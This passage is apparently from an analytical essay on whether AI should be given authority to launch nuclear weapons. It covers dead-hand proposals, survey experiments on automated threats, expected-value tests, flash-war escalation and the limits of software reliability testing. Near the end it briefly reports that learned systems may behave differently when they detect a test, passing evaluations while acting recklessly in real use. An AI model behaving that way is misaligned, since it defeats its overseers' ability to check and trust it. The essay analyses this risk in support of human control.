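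In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) denied that the new weapons had changed the strategic balance. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and manoeuvres towards the target, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile. The president would know less about where it was going but have more time to respond. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo could destroy a coastal city, but not STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. O'Brien acknowledged that submarine-launched cruise missiles endanger Washington, but noted that they have done so for decades. After an attack, American missile submarines would still be at sea.

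This is a good reply to the claim that America could lose its ability to retaliate. It is less convincing as evidence that a president would always have time to make a considered decision. To address that problem, O'Brien suggests keeping more leaders alive for longer, with mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. The United States could also copy Britain's letters of last resort. All of these are easier to understand than an AI that has to interpret a nuclear war, though not always cheaper to build.

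He also doubts that the AI would have reliable data. An enemy might send false signals before a war, and fighting could damage the satellites and communications that the system depends on. Unlike a Go program, which always has complete information about the board, a launch system could lose half its sensors in a conventional war and have to determine whether the loss was the start of a nuclear one.

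Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a stronger second strike means accepting many American deaths before responding. But an automatic response would not prevent those deaths, because launching missiles at Russia does not stop Russian missiles already in the air. It could at most save some American missiles from being destroyed in their silos, or destroy Russian weapons that had not yet been fired. The main benefit has to come before any attack, if knowing that the response will be quick makes the enemy less likely to launch one.

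How much a state would benefit from automating the decision depends on how much of its arsenal and command system it expects to survive an attack. A state with vulnerable missiles and poor communications has more reason to worry than one that keeps most of its weapons at sea. ChinaTalk claims that the United States does not need an automated chain of command but that Russia does.

### The proposal in 2024

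Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in March 2024, in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. This version gives the president a larger role. After the election, the president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would store those choices and could then run in two modes.

In manual mode, the machine would analyse the warning data and show the president the stored response that best fitted the attack, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a stored response and authorise the launch itself. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy, hoping it would back off.

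Choosing in peacetime has some advantages. Presidents do not normally take part in nuclear exercises, according to Lowther and McGiffin, so a real attack would be their first experience of making the decision. Planning would let them ask questions and think about civilian casualties before any missiles are on the way. But they could get this benefit from manual mode, or just from taking part in exercises, so it is not an argument for letting the system launch.

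Lowther and McGiffin say that their system would not give AI the authority to decide, because the president would have chosen every response. This is only partly true of automatic mode. The president would have decided how to respond to, say, a limited strike on missile silos, but the system would decide whether such a strike was happening. If it mistook a test for an attack, it would respond to an attack that had not happened, however carefully the president had chosen the response.

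They propose to guard against errors by using several algorithms of different designs. The system would pass on an assessment only if all of them agreed, and otherwise a person would step in. This is a sensible precaution, but it weakens the argument from speed. The algorithms are most likely to disagree when the evidence is confusing, and a person would then have to interpret it in the few minutes that supposedly made automation necessary.

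Lowther's more general defence is that critics expect AI to be perfect when people are not. People make mistakes under stress and conform to the group, and the current system copes through several layers of checks. He is right that AI should be compared with human performance. But the comparison has to include the harm from a mistaken launch, and it requires evidence of how often each system makes mistakes.

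The proposal to remove human judgement has little support even among people who want more AI in nuclear command. In the *PONI Live Debate*, held by the Washington research institute CSIS, one speaker favoured using AI across almost all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but not for authorising automated nuclear launches without a human on the loop. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired American general Shanahan sees a growing international consensus that AI must not replace human judgement in launch decisions.

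### Do automated threats work?

Nobody has real cases to study, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in Britain. They asked people to imagine that Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons.

People then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO crossed this line. In one form of the threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that the orders were real and, in the automated case, that the system was on.

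The first study recruited 800 members of the public in September 2023. About 400 read each form of the explicit threat. Both kinds of explicit threat were more effective than the vague warning. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent.

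Schwartz and Horowitz suspected that some of their wording exaggerated the difference between the automated and human threats. In their first study, participants read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, although a real system might have an override. They removed this sentence and the matching one about Putin for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024, and left both out again when they surveyed 117 members of parliament (MPs) that October. Each MP read both threats in random order.

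The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| Study | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Opposition to crossing Putin's line | Perceived risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | About 12 points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | About 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024, weaker wording | Higher | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant | Higher |
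| MPs, 2024, weaker wording | 0.6 points higher, not significant | 0.18 points higher on a 7-point scale (p ≈ 0.04) | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The evidence from MPs matters most, because they are closer to the people who would face such a threat. On one measure, they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, with a p-value of about 0.01. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no effect. However, the p-values seem to come from tests for a difference in the expected direction only. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double them, and the result on a separate seven-point scale would then miss the usual cut-off of 0.05.

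The MPs' answers also fit poorly with the commitment argument, which holds that automation makes people back down by convincing them that a launch is more likely. The MPs were somewhat more willing to back down in response to the automated threat, yet they put the chance of a launch at about 39 percent under both threats. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to an unprecedented threat. Either explanation could be true, but Schelling's reasoning predicts neither effect.

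The results give a government some reason to think that an automated threat could frighten the other side. They do not show how a cabinet would respond when it had its own intelligence reports and faced real missiles. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), states without qualification that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is a fair summary of the first public survey, but it overstates the results for the MPs.

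### The enemy has to believe it

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American bomber attacks the Soviet Union before the Soviets have told anyone about the doomsday machine they have built. The machine cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. Perimeter had the same weakness while it was secret, except to the extent that American intelligence knew about it.

An announcement may not be enough either. A foreign government cannot check launch software for a hidden override as easily as a driver can see a steering wheel fly out of a car. It would have good reason to suspect an override, because any sane leader would want to be able to stop a malfunction. In the experiments, intelligence agencies resolved this doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty about whether the system was on could make the threat less effective.

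A government could claim to have such a system when it did not. If the enemy believed the bluff, the government would get the deterrent effect without the danger and would not need to build the system. If the enemy doubted it, the threat would again depend on the government's word, which is the problem the machine was meant to solve. Letting the enemy inspect the software might help, but it could also show the enemy how to fool or disable it.

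Both sides can also commit themselves in this way. If each driver throws away the steering wheel before noticing that the other has done the same, they crash. Similarly, two governments with automatic systems could become committed to incompatible demands, and neither could then change its mind and give way.

Finally, the experiments tested a threat made by an invader. Lowther and McGiffin want a system that responds to a nuclear attack on the United States, whereas the imaginary Russian system would launch if NATO sent aircraft to help an ally. The threshold example suggests that automation would be more useful to the invader. Most governments already believe that a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country could bring retaliation. They have much more reason to doubt that a leader would risk national destruction to keep a piece of Estonia, so a machine could remove more doubt in that case.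 A state might build a dead hand purely for defence, but it could perhaps change the trigger just by changing the software, and its neighbours would have to take the government's word that it had not.

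## When would handing over the decision be rational?

An automatic launch system might make a disabling attack less likely, because an enemy could no longer hope that the leaders would die or hesitate. It might also fire at a country that had not attacked. A government thinking of building one has to weigh any reduction in the first risk against any increase in the second. The usual way is to compare expected values, multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability.

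### A test for the trade

On that basis, automation is worth having only if

(fall in attack risk) × (loss from an attack) > (rise in mistaken-launch risk) × (loss from a mistaken launch)

where both risks are chances per year. Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose a country has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of suffering an attack that disables its forces, and automation would halve it. The fall in attack risk is then 1 in 20,000. If an attack and a mistaken launch would be equally bad, the two losses cancel out. Automation then pays only if it adds less than 1 in 20,000 to the yearly chance of a mistaken launch.

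This limit stays the same whether a nuclear war would kill ten million people or end civilisation, because the losses cancel out. It does depend on the other assumptions, and each row below changes one of them and holds the rest fixed.

| Assumption | Largest acceptable rise in mistaken launches |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 20,000 a year |
| Attack risk is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Attack risk is 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
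| Automation prevents every attack | 1 in 10,000 |
| Automation prevents one attack in a hundred | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A mistaken launch is twice as bad as an attack | 1 in 40,000 |
| A mistaken launch is half as bad as an attack | 1 in 10,000 |

The relative size of the losses probably matters least. A country that fired at a nuclear-armed enemy by mistake would expect missiles in return, so a mistaken launch and a successful disabling attack could end in much the same war. Someone who counts deaths on both sides might call the mistaken launch twice as bad, because the disabling attack could leave the attacker's cities standing. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing would choose a higher ratio, but a ratio of a hundred is hard to defend.

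The estimate of the attack risk, however, could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett's *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* describes 14 ways a nuclear war could start and notes that scholars have paid little attention to its overall probability.

The share of attacks that automation would prevent is just as uncertain, and it could be close to zero if the enemy already expects submarines to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly predicts that the effect of military AI in general on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike forces.

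Automation might even invite an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which some teams of officers, officials and academics could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. Many did, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with this option launched a nuclear attack. This does not prove that the vulnerability caused the attacks, but an enemy planning a first strike would have an obvious reason to try to hack a computer that could launch by itself.

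The test also leaves out what happens if the enemy attacks anyway. In the starting case, automation prevents half of the attacks, so a 1 in 20,000 chance remains, and the machine would then retaliate in situations where a leader might have refused. If that retaliation did as much harm as the attack, it would cancel the whole benefit, and the permitted rise in mistaken launches would be zero. This matters only to a government that cares about people in the enemy country or the effects on the rest of the world, and only if its leaders would have held back.

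### If people make more mistakes than the machine

The test concerns a change in mistaken launches, so it requires an estimate of how often people would launch by mistake. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate this for the United States and Russia in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*.

In Barrett and colleagues' model, a false alarm has to pass through several stages before it causes a war. When one sensor system reports a possible launch, the operators hold a conference to check it. If a second sensor system supports the report, they hold a more serious one, a Threat Assessment Conference. If they then have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch. The model's alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, when the operators held between 43 and 255 of the first kind of conference a year, and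 either none or two of the second. Barrett and colleagues combined these rates with estimates of how likely an alarm was to reach the next stage, and ran the model 10,000 times with different values.

The average result was a 2 percent chance per year that one of the two countries would launch in response to a false alarm. The median was 0.9 percent, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median dropped to 0.3 percent.

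These figures are rough. No leader has launched on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues had to estimate the chance of it from a small number of false alarms. They think some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that the model omits other things that could go wrong. They advise readers to rely on the ranges more than on any single number.

Even so, the median is much larger than the permitted rise. Split evenly between the two countries, it comes to 0.45 percent a year for each, or ninety times 1 in 20,000. If people are that unreliable, a machine that launched by mistake just 2 percent more often than they do would fail the test, while one that did so 2 percent less often would pass even if it deterred nobody.

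The case for automation is strongest if people launch by mistake more often than the machine would. Automation is then better on both counts, and the government no longer has to know the risk of attack. People might make more such mistakes because a president woken at night has a few minutes to absorb a briefing, while a computer does not get tired or frightened and can compare far more sensor data in the same time.

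To claim this, however, a government would need to know both error rates under the conditions in which the system would operate. An average over quiet years is a poor guide to a crisis, when both people and software see unusual data. According to RAND, the United States did not appear in 2016 to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes one for AI that assists people in nuclear command. It would test models on data like those they would meet in use, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and with teams trying to hack or deceive the system. An automatic launcher would need at least as much testing, and an error rate as low as 1 in 20,000 is very hard to demonstrate that way.

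The government would also need to know what kinds of mistake the machine would make. In 1979 a training tape in a live American warning computer caused a false alarm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real, because a realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Software that reads sensors better than people do would not have helped, because someone had to look outside the sensor data to find the error.

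Finally, the present system is not the only alternative to automation. Barrett and colleagues also modelled changes that leave people in charge:

| Change | Median yearly chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.5% |
| Both countries do so | 0.3% |
| One country lowers its alert level half of the time | 0.7% |
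| Both countries do so | 0.5% |

Moving the submarines much further away gives leaders more time to find out that an alarm is false, provided the other country believes that the submarines have moved. Their missiles have enough range to reach their targets from there. If one country did this, the risk in the model would fall by 0.4 percentage points, eighty times the benefit of automation in the starting case. The model may be badly wrong, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for automation to look like the better first step.

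### The two errors

A command system can launch by mistake, or it can fail to respond to a real attack. Missiles launched by mistake cannot be recalled. If the system fails to respond, the country loses whatever the enemy destroys, but any surviving forces can still retaliate hours or days later.

This affects how sure anyone should be before launching on warning. Let q be the chance that a warning is real. Launching at once makes sense only if

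q × (gain from launching at once in a real attack) > (1 − q) × (loss from a mistaken launch)

Suppose the loss from a mistaken launch is 100. If submarines could retaliate later, firing the silo missiles before they are hit might gain only 1, so a leader should be more than 99 percent sure that an attack is under way before firing them. If the country has no other weapons and launching at once gains 50, being 67 percent sure is enough.

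Attacks are so rare that it is difficult to be 99 percent sure one is happening. The American figures in Barrett and colleagues' model imply six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years, all caused by false alarms. If a real attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, such a conference is about 8,600 times more likely to result from a false alarm than from an attack. Further evidence, such as hundreds of missiles on radar, could change this, and an attack would already be more likely in a crisis. But a system that ignored how rare attacks are would greatly overestimate the chance that a warning was real.

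A machine's deterrent value depends on the enemy believing that it will respond. If engineers programmed it to launch only when it calculated at least a 99 percent probability of an attack, it might not respond to an attack that damaged its sensors or looked ambiguous, and the enemy could plan for that. With the same sensors, engineers can make retaliation more certain only by lowering that threshold, which would cause more mistaken launches. The two sides of the decision test are therefore linked, and a government cannot assume both the full deterrent benefit of a low threshold and the low error rate of a high one.

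A system like Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions, avoids most false alarms but cannot launch missiles before a first strike hits them. This matters little for a country with submarines or well-hidden mobile launchers, but a country with a few missiles in known locations might have nothing left to fire.

That country has the best reason to automate, but it could also change its forces. Lin points out that eliminating missiles vulnerable to a first strike, such as those in silos, would reduce the danger from false warnings, because there would be no need to launch early. He takes no position on whether the United States should do this. A poorer state might not be able to afford submarines to replace them, and would then have to choose between a machine that could launch too hastily and a weak deterrent.

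Lin also suggests that an automatic launch system would be less dangerous if people had an independent way to disable missiles launched by accident. This would make the two errors less unequal. However, an enemy would try to steal any command that could disable a missile in flight. A government that feared such a theft might well refuse to install the command, and an enemy that expected someone to use it would find the threat to launch less convincing.

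### When both sides automate

So far, the enemy's only choice has been whether to attack. It might also build its own system, and the two systems would then react to each other.

Suppose that country A's system misreads an exercise and raises its alert by one step. Country B's system responds to every step with 1.3 steps, and A's responds to each of those with 0.8. A's engineers could test their software and find that it always reacts by less than the provocation. But each new increase in A's alert is 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04, times as large as the one before, so the alert keeps rising until one side launches. If B's figure were 1.0, each increase would be 0.8 times the one before, and A's alert would level off five steps above where it started. Whether there is a war therefore depends on a number in B's software that A does not know. A's system might also treat B's higher alert as confirmation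 that its first reading was right.

Real systems would be more complicated, but the problem does not depend on the details. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) recommends that militaries evaluate how new systems could cause escalation and play more war games. War games can reveal some dangerous combinations, but A's players would still have to guess how B's software works.

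The defence analyst Paul Scharre called this kind of escalation a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018). He took the idea from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones stock index fell nearly 10 percent in minutes.

According to the official account quoted in Mother Jones (2010), an automated program was set to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the future level of the market). It sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion, in roughly 15 minutes. Other sellers joined in and there were too few buyers. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's safety mechanism stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the original program went on selling until 2:51, while prices were rising.

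The pause therefore worked even though nobody had fixed the program. The damage came largely from interactions between the program and other traders, many of them also automated. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains that researchers have disputed the official account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said he was significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. If he did exploit other programs' behaviour, the comparison becomes more worrying, because a military enemy would try to do the same.

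War differs from trading in several ways, most of which make the problem worse. An exchange can halt all its traders at once, but no one has that authority over two states at war. As Scharre puts it, there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those that markets introduced after 2010. But a state that paused its own system would have to trust its opponent to do the same, just when it had most reason to fear an attack.

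Markets also recover. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that prices came back quickly after the flash crash, while a flash war could do catastrophic harm. Regulators also get plenty of practice. Scharre reports that American exchanges triggered more than 1,000 circuit breakers on one day in August 2015. States could not refine a nuclear safety mechanism by watching it fail that often.

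In other respects war is slower and safer than trading. Trading programs deal with each other constantly, while a launch system might sit idle for decades. Missiles take up to half an hour to arrive, and moving forces takes longer still, so people may have time to notice that something is wrong, but they can use that time only if they are allowed to interrupt the system before it launches. Cyberwarfare, however, already moves at machine speed, and Scharre told the podcaster Rodriguez that he expects AI to be adopted fastest and most dangerously there. A cyber exchange that spread into a country's warning network could look like preparation for a first strike.

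If A's decision to automate leads B to do the same, the decision test must also count B's mistaken launches, because they would hit A. If the two systems are equally reliable and the benefit to deterrence is the same as before, each could add at most 1 in 40,000 a year to the risk of a mistaken launch for A's decision to pass the test. This limit does not yet account for the two systems reacting to each other.

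### Expected value or precaution?

Expected value suits an insurance company, which can average its losses over thousands of policies and knows roughly how often people claim. A government deciding whether to automate nuclear launch cannot average its losses this way, and its probabilities are mostly guesses. The top of Barrett and colleagues' 90 percent range is 350 times the bottom. With estimates this uncertain, a small change in assumptions can reverse the conclusion, and the government may not survive to correct a mistake.

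Precautionary rules give less weight to the best guess and more to the worst outcome. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a version of this reasoning when they discuss why some MPs backed down from an automated threat, and compare it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case hell exists. On this reasoning, when the stakes are very high and the chances very uncertain, it is sensible to make the worst outcome less likely, even if it was already unlikely. By a similar argument, a government should not open a new and poorly understood route to nuclear war in return for a speculative gain in deterrence.

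A supporter of automation can reply that keeping people in charge is also a gamble. Nuclear war is possible under both options, so comparing only their worst outcomes gives no reason to prefer either. Minimising the chance of the worst outcome requires the same guesses as maximising expected value, and it gives the same answer if an attack and a mistaken launch are equally bad. A government that refused to change anything until it was certain would also be accepting the risk of a mistaken launch in the meantime. At Barrett and colleagues' median rate, the chance of at least one such launch in twenty years is about one in six.

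This is a good objection to precaution based only on the size of the disaster, but there are better grounds for precaution. A government that keeps people in charge can still automate later if the evidence improves. Reversing automation is harder, because by then its rival may have copied the system, and switching it off could look like weakness. There is also more evidence about how people perform, since they have dealt with real alarms for decades and nobody has comparable experience of a machine with authority to launch.

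A government could allow for this by requiring automation to pass the test on every plausible set of numbers, including the pessimistic ones. It is quite plausible that existing submarines already deter any attack that a machine would deter. To pass in that case, the machine would have to launch by mistake no more often than people do, and the argument about commitment, the main reason for wanting such a machine, would not count in its favour. The machine would also have to match people who had more time to decide, because a government can give them that time by moving its submarines or lowering its alert level.

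## What does a perfect early record show?

A launch system that had judged every alarm correctly for years would look safe, and its supporters could argue that its record justified giving it the authority to decide. The best-known version of this argument is in James Cameron's film *Terminator 2* (1991), in which the US military refits its stealth bombers with computers so that they can fly without crews. The bombers fly with "a perfect operational record", and a bill to fund a larger system called Skynet passes. Humans no longer make decisions in strategic defence, and less than a month later Skynet starts a nuclear war.

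An operational record shows how many times a system had to act and how many of those times it acted correctly. In the film, people infer from the bombers' record that a different system can defend the country, although flying a bomber and judging whether an attack is under way are very different tasks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) raised a milder version of this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked whether software that lands an aircraft and software that carries the pilot's commands to the wings are similar enough for experience with one to be evidence about the other, and concluded that nobody had a convincing way to measure the similarity.

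The argument is more plausible if the system has already been doing the job, for instance by assessing real alarms without the power to launch, but a short record still supports only a modest claim.

### What a hundred successes can rule out

Suppose a system has the same chance p of responding wrongly to each alarm, and the alarms are independent. The chance that it handles n alarms without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3 percent, the system has about a 5 percent chance of handling 100 alarms without a mistake (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and if p is higher, the chance is smaller. After 100 successes, an engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 percent.

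The same calculation works for any number of trials. The highest rate the engineer cannot rule out is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A hundred successes are not enough to rule out a failure rate of 3 percent per alarm, though the true rate could be far lower, or even zero. If it were 3 percent and there were one alarm a year, the chance of at least one failure in the next thirty years would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent.

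The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a single best estimate instead. It starts with the assumption that every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, then updates on the record. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 101/102 after 100 successes.

The chance of another hundred successes in a row is 101/102 × 102/103 × … × 200/201. Almost everything cancels, leaving 101/201, or about a half. On this rule, a system with 100 successes has about a 50 percent chance of failing at least once in the next 100 trials. Littlewood and Strigini get a similar result for software that runs continuously. For an observer with no earlier knowledge, software that has run for any period without failure has an even chance of running just as long again without failure.

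| Alarms handled without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in the next 30 alarms, at that bound | The same chance by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% | 73% |
| 100 | 3% | 60% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Laplace's starting point is too pessimistic for a carefully engineered product. Nobody would install a launch system if they thought it as likely to fail half the time as almost never. A more confident observer might start by assuming the system had already passed 1,000 trials. The 100 real successes would bring the total to 1,100, and the upper bound would fall only from 0.30 to 0.27 percent. Nearly all of that observer's confidence would come from whatever justified assuming the first 1,000 successes, rather than from the perfect record.

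### Sixty thousand years

In the worked example of the decision test, automation was worthwhile only if it added less than 1 in 20,000 a year to the risk of a mistaken launch. If we assume for now that people in the same position would almost never launch by mistake, the machine's own rate has to be below that limit. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 60,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch, or about 600 years for each of a hundred systems running side by side.

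More frequent alarms would not shorten the time needed to show that the system meets the risk limit. With ten alarms a year instead of one, the system would build up its record ten times faster, but each alarm could carry only a tenth as much risk if the yearly total was to stay within the limit.

A supporter might object that the rule of three doesn't account for the possibility that the software has no serious fault. Suppose there is one alarm a year, and engineers think the software is as likely to have a serious fault as not. If it has one, the fault causes a mistaken launch in some fixed share of alarms. The table shows what the engineers should believe after a hundred alarms without a failure.

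| Share of alarms in which the fault causes a launch | Chance that the fault is still there | Overall risk per year, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 5% | 27 times as high |
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 54 times as high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 9.5 times as high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | About equal |

The record is good evidence against a frequent fault but almost no evidence against a rare one, because a system with a rare fault would probably have passed as well. The system comes close to the limit only in the last row, where the engineers already knew that any fault would be very rare.

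Software often contains faults that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem before anyone proposed an AI launch system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software that was allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that engineers testing a single copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they should still expect to wait 114 years.

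They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the first six fixes cut the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. But on the fitted trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The worst faults tend to appear first, so progress slows as the software improves. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

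Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. If the versions fail independently, very few mistakes get through. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

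Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 proposal relies on a similar safeguard, because their system would act only if several algorithms of different designs agreed. If each of three algorithms mistook one false alarm in a hundred for an attack, and their errors were independent, all three would make the same mistake only once in a million false alarms. If the same alarms fooled all three, it could happen once in a hundred. Engineers would have to measure how often the algorithms failed together, and for very rare failures that takes as long as testing the whole system.

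One important exception to these results favours the launch system. Flight software has to respond many times a second, but a launch system may have to respond only once a year. Butler and Finelli calculate that software that receives one input a month could meet their aviation target after 16 days of testing, provided each test took a tenth of a second. Similarly, engineers could run 60,000 one-minute simulated alarms in about six weeks.

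Simulation can therefore supply enough trials, but they also have to resemble real alarms. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long tests practical. The main doubts are now about the simulated environment and the method for deciding whether each answer was correct. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

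Industry standards have not solved the problem either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also says that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

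### When the next alarm is different

All of these calculations assume that future alarms will be like past ones. A launch system's most important alarms probably will not be.

In peacetime nearly every alarm is false. After a hundred false alarms, a machine that could never launch because its transmitter was broken would have the same perfect record as a machine with excellent judgement. The record is evidence about mistaken launches, but not about whether the machine would respond to a real attack, which it must do to deter one.

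A peacetime record is also poor evidence about mistaken launches in a crisis. If only three of the hundred alarms came during a crisis, the upper bound on the failure rate in a crisis, based on those three successes, is 63 percent. Pooling them with the other 97 lowers the bound to 3 percent, but assumes that alarms are no harder to judge in a crisis than in peacetime.

Engineers can often rely on results from similar conditions. A bridge that has carried ten tonnes will normally carry nine. In software, however, a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. Littlewood and Strigini point out that programs usually fail because of a particular combination of events, not because of excessive load. A system could handle 50 or 52 missiles on radar, yet fail at 51 because of an error that affects only that case.

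An enemy can also look for such a case. A fault that would appear by chance once in 10,000 years might appear the day after a foreign intelligence service discovered it. The enemy would probably look for a pattern of attack that the software would classify as harmless. A third country, or a group that wanted two rivals to fight, might look for a harmless event that the software would classify as an attack. Past accident statistics are of little use for predicting deliberate attempts to cause an accident.

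The software also changes. An update can fix one fault and introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Strictly speaking, a system with thirty years of service and an update last month has a one-month record. Engineers can carry over some of the earlier evidence if the change was small and they understand its effects. They could also stop updating the software, but the enemy would keep developing new missiles and decoys.

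Copies of a system can make a record look longer than it is. If a hundred command posts run the same software on the same satellite data and all dismiss one false alarm, they have passed one trial, not a hundred. They could also all fail together, a danger Scharre describes for fleets of autonomous weapons with a common flaw. In the film, every bomber's computers come from the same maker, so the size of the fleet adds less evidence than it seems to.

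A learned system may also behave differently when it detects that it is in a test, as some current AI models can. Engineers could then run a million more trials without learning how it behaves outside tests. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If test data were cleaner than real data, training could produce a model that acted cautiously on clean data, and so passed every test, but acted recklessly on messy data.

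### The dispute over missile defence

American computer scientists argued about many of these problems in the 1980s. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), would have used satellites and ground stations to track thousands of objects and shoot down the warheads among them. Its software would have had to run most of the battle without human help, because a missile's flight lasts only about half an hour.

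David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent years on programs for military aircraft, joined the official panel on battle-management computing and resigned from it in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a set of eight short essays, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. He said he had no objection to weapons research in general and had based his conclusions on the engineering.

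He thought the programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day of the battle. The software would run on a network that the enemy was destroying, so nobody could predict which parts would still work. It would also be larger than any earlier software system.

But Parnas's main concern was testing. He wrote that no large software system had ever entered service without extensive trials under realistic conditions, and that faults still appeared in battle after such trials. Military software became reliable because people repaired it in use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile defence system would have to work in its first real battle, which would end before anyone could correct the program. Parnas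 (1986) wrote in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that nobody could verify the software "by actual use".

The panel he had left disagreed. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the necessary hardware and software could be within reach in several years, if the designers planned the weapons and the software together. The panel criticised the contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as something to add later.

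The panel recommended a loosely coordinated system in which groups of satellites could fight largely on their own. Tight coordination would help avoid shooting twice at the same target, but the panel estimated that it would improve performance in such cases by only about 20 percent, and it would make the software much harder to test. With less coordination, engineers could test small parts of the system and infer how the whole would perform.

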